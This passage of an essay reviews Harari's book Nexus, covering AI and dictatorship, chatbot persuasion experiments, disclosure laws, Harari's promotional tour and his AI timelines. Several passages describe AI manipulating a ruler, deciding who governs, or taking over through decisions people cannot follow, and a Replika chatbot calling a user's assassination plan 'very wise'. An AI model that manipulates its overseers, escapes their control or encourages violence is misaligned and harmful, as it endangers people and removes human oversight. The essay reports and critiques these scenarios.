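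The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a similar argument in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay for Foreign Affairs. Using reasoning and examples, they warned that AI trained on what people say under censorship can confirm a ruler's existing beliefs and make them seem objective when they are not. Eddie Yang, another political scientist, tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using an experiment and data from a Chinese censorship programme. He found that AI censors less accurately when earlier censorship and repression have removed more of the relevant material from its training data. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people say what they really think. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily restore accuracy, but data from freer countries helped.

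AI helps autocrats suppress protest, and Harari is probably right about that danger. There is much less reason to believe the other half of his argument, that AI would have saved the Soviet economy.

### The dictator's new subordinate

Harari's other warning is addressed to dictators themselves. He told Gardels that democratic revolutions never toppled a Roman emperor, whereas generals, governors and relatives overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of them. Modern figures point the same way. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32. (Ceaușescu fell to an uprising, but only after the army changed sides.)

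*Nexus* illustrates the danger AI poses to a ruler with the story of Sejanus, commander of the emperor Tiberius's guard. After Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26, Sejanus controlled most of what reached him from Rome. An AI that summarises every report for a ruler would be in the same position. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius was saved by a second source of information, a letter that his sister-in-law Antonia sent by a trusted slave, and he had Sejanus killed in 31. A modern ruler could likewise compare the answers of several AI systems, but this defence is limited because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Tiberius also still depended on subordinates. Macro, who helped to bring down Sejanus, took over his post and, according to Tacitus, had Tiberius smothered.

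Harari also imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator in the night to tell him that his defence minister is planning a coup. The dictator may die if he ignores the warning, but if he has the minister killed, the algorithm has in effect decided who governs. Splice Today's *Yuval Noah Harari Cries Wolf in His New Book on AI* ridicules the scene as the product of a feverish imagination. The scene is melodramatic, but it illustrates an ordinary problem, which is that the ruler has no independent way to check the warning. *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, a long summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, describes the resulting dilemma, that an institution expert and independent enough to supervise the AI would also be strong enough to limit the dictator.

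Harari adds that a regime cannot frighten a chatbot as it frightens a journalist, and that a chatbot may take a constitution's promise of free speech literally. The evidence so far is against him. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while the American models refused under 3 per cent. A government can frighten the company that makes a chatbot instead. Still, Harari's warning is mostly about agents, and controlling an agent that carries out long tasks alone is harder than teaching a chatbot to avoid a subject.

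Harari thinks democracies are safer because many people and institutions share power. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president, he told Spotmedia, might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only one paranoid person. But democracy's protection can shrink. In the afterword he wrote for the paperback in March 2025, Harari accuses the Trump administration of replacing human officials with opaque digital ones, according to Pedro Doria's wiki.

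### Data colonies and the Silicon Curtain

Harari also expects AI to divide countries from one another. He uses the term "data colonialism" for a repeat of the old trade in raw materials, in which a colony exported cotton and bought back cloth. In the new version, people in a poorer country supply data from their medical scans, purchases and social media posts, a company abroad trains AI on it, and the country buys the finished service. The profits, the skilled jobs and most of the tax revenue stay abroad. Harari cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that China and North America will receive about 70 per cent of AI's economic benefits by 2030.

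The worry about dependence is reasonable, but unlike cotton, data can be shared without being given up. A hospital that shares its scans still has them. It usually lacks computing power, engineers and money, which are much harder to copy.

Computing power is also where the "Silicon Curtain" is now most visible. Harari uses the term for a division of the world into an American and a Chinese digital sphere, each with its own hardware, software and rules. He fears that people on either side will end up in "separate information cocoons" and that their governments will find it harder to cooperate. The US government has since strengthened the division with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using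 such chips in other countries without importing them, so the rule extends the division to places that belong to neither side. Software is much less divided, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download and run.

The two governments were also holding talks at the time, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

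The two countries had been more specific in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is one of the decisions Harari fears a dictator might delegate to AI. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), a review for Philosophy Now, finds Harari's hope for global cooperation vague, and the Shenzhen talks were almost as vague.

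### Fake intimacy

Harari worries about conversation in democracies. Engagement algorithms competed for people's attention, but language models can also compete for their affection. In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, an essay adapted from the book, Harari (2024) argues that a close friend can change our opinions in a way that mass media cannot, and that chatbots can now mass-produce such friendships. Chatbots don't need feelings to do this; they only have to make people feel attached to them.

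Harari gives two cases. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and afraid of being turned off. He went public, and Google fired him. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but is more interested in the fact that he risked his job for the chatbot. The other case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was nineteen when he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a "girlfriend" he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he planned to assassinate the queen, the chatbot called the plan "very wise".

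Harari concedes that Chail apparently already had mental difficulties and that the idea of killing the queen was his own. Chail also wanted revenge for the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. His case shows that a chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person in a terrible plan, but neither his case nor Lemoine's shows that someone can use artificial friends to win an election. Nobody had designed LaMDA to recruit defenders.

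Reason's reviewer doubts that almost everyone will soon believe ideologies made by AI, and says Harari draws this conclusion from the fact that some people believe QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. The reviewer argues that QAnon appealed to people already inclined to such theories, and that much evidence suggests beliefs are less malleable than intellectuals suppose. This is largely right for older media. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 American political advertisements on about 34,000 people and found very small average effects, regardless of who made or watched the advertisements.

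Conversation with an AI has larger effects. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The version they tuned hardest for persuasion moved people by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, more than a third of the effect of ordinary conversations remained.

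In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates, with 2,306 people in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

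These results weaken Reason's objection but don't refute it. The volunteers had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. Rival campaigns can also use the same technique, and the shifts were smallest in the American presidential race, where most people already had firm opinions.

The experiments give less support to Harari's explanation. He writes that the more we tell a bot about ourselves, the better it can adapt its arguments to us. In the British experiments, such personalisation added less than one point. Models were more persuasive when they supplied many facts and apparent facts, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive version, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. The experiments tested only a few minutes of argument, so intimacy built up over several months may still add something.

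Robinson repeats another of the book's claims, that people in one study recognised false statements written by humans but believed those written by AI. The study, by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues (2023), found a much smaller difference. Its roughly 700 participants recognised about 92 per cent of the false tweets written by people and 89 per cent of those written by GPT-3.

### The ban on counterfeit humans

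Harari's best-known remedy is to outlaw bots that pose as people. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared such bots to counterfeit money. Harari argues that if people can't tell whether they are talking to a person, they stop trusting one another, just as traders stop trusting a currency full of forgeries. He would let AIs teach, advise and join debates if they identify themselves. He answers the complaint that this restricts free speech by saying that the right belongs to humans.

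He also writes that nobody bothered to outlaw fake humans before the rise of AI, but California partly did so in 2018. Its law forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A second Californian law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots such as Replika. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the company must say it is not one. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also issue a reminder at least every three hours in a long conversation.

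The European Union has gone further. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design any AI that deals directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule is close to what Harari asked for, though it will be hard to enforce against an anonymous propagandist abroad.

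Disclosing that a message comes from an AI may protect trust but do little to make the message less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them. Disclosure under Harari's ban would also have given Chail no new information, because he already knew that Sarai was software.

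### Companies, surveillance and institutions

Another remedy is to hold companies responsible for what their algorithms promote, as distinct from what their users post. An American appeals court drew this distinction in August 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that the federal law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts did not protect TikTok's own recommendations. It treated the recommendations as the company's own speech, which is slightly awkward for Harari.

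He proposes four principles for surveillance, which he accepts will continue in some form:

- Benevolence means that whoever collects information about a person should use it to help that person. A family doctor already works under this rule. A platform that sells advertisers access to its users' weaknesses breaks it.
- Decentralisation means keeping, say, health, police and insurance records apart, even if merging them would be more efficient.
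- Under mutuality, citizens who submit to more monitoring by governments and companies gain more power to inspect them in return.
- The last principle is to leave room for change and rest, so that a score from years ago does not fix someone's future and people have time when nobody is assessing them.

These principles would have obstructed the Securitate, and decentralisation in particular is a sensible safeguard against central control. Mutuality is the hardest to apply, because the right to inspect a system is of little use if nobody can explain its decisions. Harari doubts that the EU's "right to an explanation" can fully solve this problem.

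Reason calls the proposals "strangely muted" for a writer who thinks democracy is drowning in information. In a line above *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (Immerwahr, 2024), a review of the book, the Atlantic asked whether Harari's alarming warning helps us to avoid the dangers. The criticism is strongest on the danger Harari fears most, a dictator who trusts an algorithm with his army. A ban on fake humans does nothing about that danger, and Harari has only advice for the dictator, which he gave through Gardels: "Don't rush to embrace AI."

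Harari answers that nobody can write all the rules in advance, because AI will produce dangers its makers have not foreseen. He therefore puts more trust in institutions, staffed by people but using computers, that can notice mistakes and respond to them. He also points out that dictators cooperated with democracies to limit the danger of nuclear war, and that they too have reason to fear losing control. This is a fair reply to the demand for a complete plan, but *Nexus* says little about what powers such institutions should have, who would pay for them, or when they could order a company or an army to switch a system off.

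## How Harari and his company Sapienship promoted the book

Harari's remedies require governments to pass laws and pay for new institutions, and he has tried to bring that about mainly by persuading the public. Since August 2024 he has presented the argument of *Nexus*, with increasing urgency, to newspaper readers, podcast listeners, students, and the politicians and executives at Davos.

### Sapienship

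Harari and his husband, Itzik Yahav, founded Sapienship in 2019. Yahav, its president, was previously Harari's agent and business partner, according to the Democracy & Culture Foundation. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* describes Sapienship as a "social impact company" with projects in entertainment and education. Its main goal is to focus public conversation on the most important global challenges. Landl (2022), in *Sapienship Herausforderungen*, lists these as technological disruption (including AI and bioengineering), ecological collapse and global war.

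Sapienship's more recent *Focus on our shared humanity* describes the company's mission as telling "the story we all share" so that people everywhere will trust one another and cooperate. This mission applies Harari's own theory of stories.

Immerwahr reported that Harari employs about 15 people to organise his affairs and promote his ideas. Immerwahr thinks Harari needs them because he has no smartphone and meditates for two hours a day. In LabXchange's *Collaborator Spotlight* (2025), Sapienship's head of education, Nadav Neuman, describes a team of historians, philosophers, designers and writers around the world. Harari and Yahav also co-founded a sister company, Ystudios, whose *Who we are* page describes it as giving storytellers creative and financial support.

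Sapienship makes much of its material for schools and children. It offers teachers free discussion exercises and has turned *Unstoppable Us*, Harari's illustrated history for young readers, into a detective game about DNA and evolution. Its closest counterpart to *Nexus* is "AI – The Alien Among Us", an explainer that discusses the dangers of AI and some possible solutions in the context of the history of human intelligence and cooperation. The explainer shares the book's subject and its use of the word "alien", but Sapienship does not present it as a companion to the book.

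It is unclear how much Sapienship did for *Nexus*. Harari thanks its staff in the acknowledgements, but published accounts of his tour mention only him and his hosts. The campaign described below is therefore attributed to Harari, and Sapienship's part in organising it can only be inferred.

### The launch and the speaking tour

Harari had tried out parts of the message beforehand. On stage at the 92nd Street Y in New York, he told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that AI's ability to simulate intimacy could "destroy trust between people and destroy the ability to have a conversation". Bremmer's company, GZERO Media, reports that he called this "a social weapon of mass destruction". GZERO Media's recording shares its title, "Why the World Isn't Fair", with a children's book Harari published in March 2024, so the event was probably promoting that book.

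The campaign for *Nexus* began on 24 August 2024, when the Guardian printed an extract. The New York Times ran Harari's essay about chatbots that compete for people's love on 4 September, and the book came out on 10 September. Harari retold the CAPTCHA story on American television. He appeared at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco with Aza Raskin, who had written the 2023 appeal to world leaders with him. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin questioned him about truth and information in The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*.

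Harari adapted the argument to his audience. In the IMF's *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024), he presented AI to economists as a threat to the trust on which economies depend. Later that month he was a guest of Rich Roll, an endurance athlete with a popular podcast. The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024) keeps the title Roll gave the episode. That title is gloomier than *Nexus*, in which Harari insists that nobody knows how the story ends.

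In March 2025 Harari spoke at Keio University in Tokyo. According to Digital Watch, by Davos in January 2026 he had begun comparing AIs to "immigrants" who will enter every country without crossing a border. In later versions they need no visas, travel at the speed of light, take jobs and seek political influence. The comparison may reach voters who worry about immigration and have never thought about AI. But unlike immigrants, chatbots don't decide to move, and the comparison leaves out the companies that bring them to a country by offering them for sale there.

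On 5 October 2026 Harari spoke with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, at Union Chapel in London, which holds 900 people. The host was Carole Cadwalladr of The Nerve, who calls herself "pretty sceptical of AI doomers". She invited him partly because he had correctly identified the threat from Silicon Valley when she interviewed him in 2015. She had trouble ending the evening because people kept shouting questions.

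Microsoft was the most surprising host. *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published on 18 November on the company's magazine site, The Humanist Review, is a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. They discuss whether much greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Suleyman's praise had already appeared on the cover material of *Nexus*, and Harari had earlier endorsed Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, so neither endorsement is disinterested. Harari has called the race between AI companies unsafe, but it is still sensible for him to talk to someone who builds advanced AI.

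### Sales

*Nexus* entered the hardcover nonfiction bestseller list for American independent bookshops at number one in the week ending 15 September, according to Authorlink's *The Indie Bestsellers List* (2024). It was number one again two weeks later, according to figures from the American Booksellers Association (2024).

*Nexus* did less well in the wider American market. On the national hardcover nonfiction list in Publishers Weekly (2024), it fell from third place to tenth in its second week. The ninth-place book sold 11,658 copies that week, so *Nexus* sold no more than that. Jonathan Haidt's book about smartphones and childhood sold 13,826 in its twenty-sixth week on the list. Harari's American publisher nevertheless calls *Nexus* a number one New York Times bestseller, which is possible because the two lists count sales differently.

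No sales total for *Nexus* alone seems to be public. Harari's books together had sold 45 million copies at the time of the Roll interview, and his British publisher now puts the figure at over 55 million, in 65 languages. Some of the increase must be copies of *Nexus*, but his older books were also selling over that period.

### What Harari signed

Harari has put his name to documents that are more specific than *Nexus* about what governments should be able to order companies to do.

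In March 2023 Harari signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused, but the laboratories did not stop.

He was also one of 25 co-authors on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, were listed first. The paper recommends that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Under its proposals for exceptionally capable future models, governments must be prepared to license development, limit how much the systems may do on their own, and halt development if worrying abilities appear. The paper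 does not show how much of this came from Harari.

Harari signed two more statements in the autumn of 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, in September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. That deadline is weeks away, and the "joint guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed in November fall well short of such an agreement. The October statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

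### From decades to 2028

In 2023 and 2024 Harari often compared current AI to an amoeba. Organic evolution took billions of years to get from amoebas to *Tyrannosaurus rex*, he said, but digital evolution is so much faster that AI might advance as far in decades. He used the comparison as an illustration, not a forecast, to stop people from judging AI by the chatbots they knew. Fortune (2023) reported from the CogX festival that he also thought there was time to act.

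Harari's timeline was much shorter by August 2026, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of the Economist, interviewed him for about an hour. He said the world might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028, a remark that El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) used in its headline. According to cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), a summary of the interview on a Taiwanese financial site, he thought it would almost certainly be too late by 2036.

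InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) quotes Harari saying in the interview that AI will take over within ten years, and then saying that this was not inevitable. He was answering a prediction by Elon Musk, and he objected to the word "inevitable" because it relieves the people building AI of responsibility. He also asked why Musk worries about immigration causing a civil war in Britain in twenty years if AI will run the planet in ten.

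The takeover he described involves no violence. DoNews' *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, sets out the steps. Financial instruments become too complicated for anyone to follow, so people hand more of the decisions to AI, which then invents instruments that nobody understands. When the markets crash, advisers tell the president that they don't know why, but that the AI recommends a certain measure. The president cannot judge the advice and takes it. The scenario is similar to the one about the dictator and his security algorithm, but it is set in a democracy and is more convincing because few people understand the bond market even now.

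He also had a new argument against treating an AI as a legal person. A human chief executive who could save a failing company by breaking the law may prefer bankruptcy to prison. An AI in the same job cannot be locked up and has no family to miss. This is a good argument for always holding some person liable for what a company does. It is a weaker argument for denying AIs every form of legal status, since a court could still fine or dissolve an AI-run company. Harari wants the law settled soon because he expects opinion on AI consciousness to change greatly once people have close relationships with AIs. In a poll of 3,000 viewers before the interview, 40 per cent said AI would never be conscious and 33 per cent said it was only a matter of time.

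Recent developments favour Harari's shorter timelines. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed unaided about 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That bears on Harari's warning that AI may one day decide which new AIs to develop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", went further than he did. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

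Other forecasters are closer to Harari's views in 2024. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The two groups were asked about different milestones, and the panel answered before the autumn's advances, but the gap is still very large. Harari's "critical thresholds" are too loosely defined for anyone to check in 2028 whether he was right. When Minton Beddoes asked him the odds that people will be wise enough, he said he didn't know but remained hopeful.

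### Against the race, but not against AI

At Union Chapel, Ressa asked Harari whether AI development should be stopped or paused. "This is obviously not what we advocate," he said. He was content with existing AI and objected only to the race to superintelligence. He had told Minton Beddoes that he would like AI development to be safe and a little slower.

Harari's willingness to keep "existing AIs" is closer than it looks to the 2023 letter he signed, which had "pause" in its title. The letter called for a temporary halt to training stronger systems, not an end to using AI, and the 2025 statement concerned only superintelligence. However, in 2023 he wanted a pause at the level of GPT-4, and by October 2026 the AIs he was content to keep were far more capable than that.

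The harder problem is deciding where the race to superintelligence begins, because companies train general models, and improvements that make a model better at diagnosis may also make it better at AI research. A rule against the race would need a measurable limit, such as a cap on the computing power used for training or a list of abilities that trigger a halt. The Science paper comes closer to this than anything Harari has said on stage.

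Harari opposed the race mainly because he saw no example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens, he said, don't control humans. But his book describes something like a counterexample in the brilliant physicists who took orders from ideologues. He could reply that physicists and ideologues are the same species and that the gap in intelligence between humans and AI may be far wider. That is a reason for caution, though the physicists' example suggests that control also depends on who runs the institutions.

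### Reception and influence

Several people who worry about AI for different reasons have welcomed *Nexus* as a way of reaching the public. Suleyman and Bill Gates praised it, as did Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for showing that facial-analysis software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Harari's publisher uses her comment that readers would be "grateful for the experience". The Future of Life Institute published a comment from Harari with its superintelligence statement, evidently because campaigners find his name useful. The main complaint about him as a communicator comes from Amanda Gefter, who says he repeats frightening stories without checking them. This is serious because people who later learn how much help GPT-4 had with the CAPTCHA may discount better-founded warnings.

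Nobody seems to have measured whether the book changed anyone's mind. Americans had become more concerned about AI before it was published. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. In 2025, the year after publication, it was 50 per cent. A national survey would hardly register a change among the book's readers, so it may still have influenced some of them.

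No law can be traced to *Nexus*. The European rule closest to the ban Harari proposes on counterfeit humans was first proposed in April 2021, and the AI Act that contains it came into force on 1 August 2024, about six weeks before the book was published. Harari told Minton Beddoes that people had recently sent him a thirty-minute video that appeared to show him lecturing, and that he watched it for a minute and a half before he was sure the speaker was not him.
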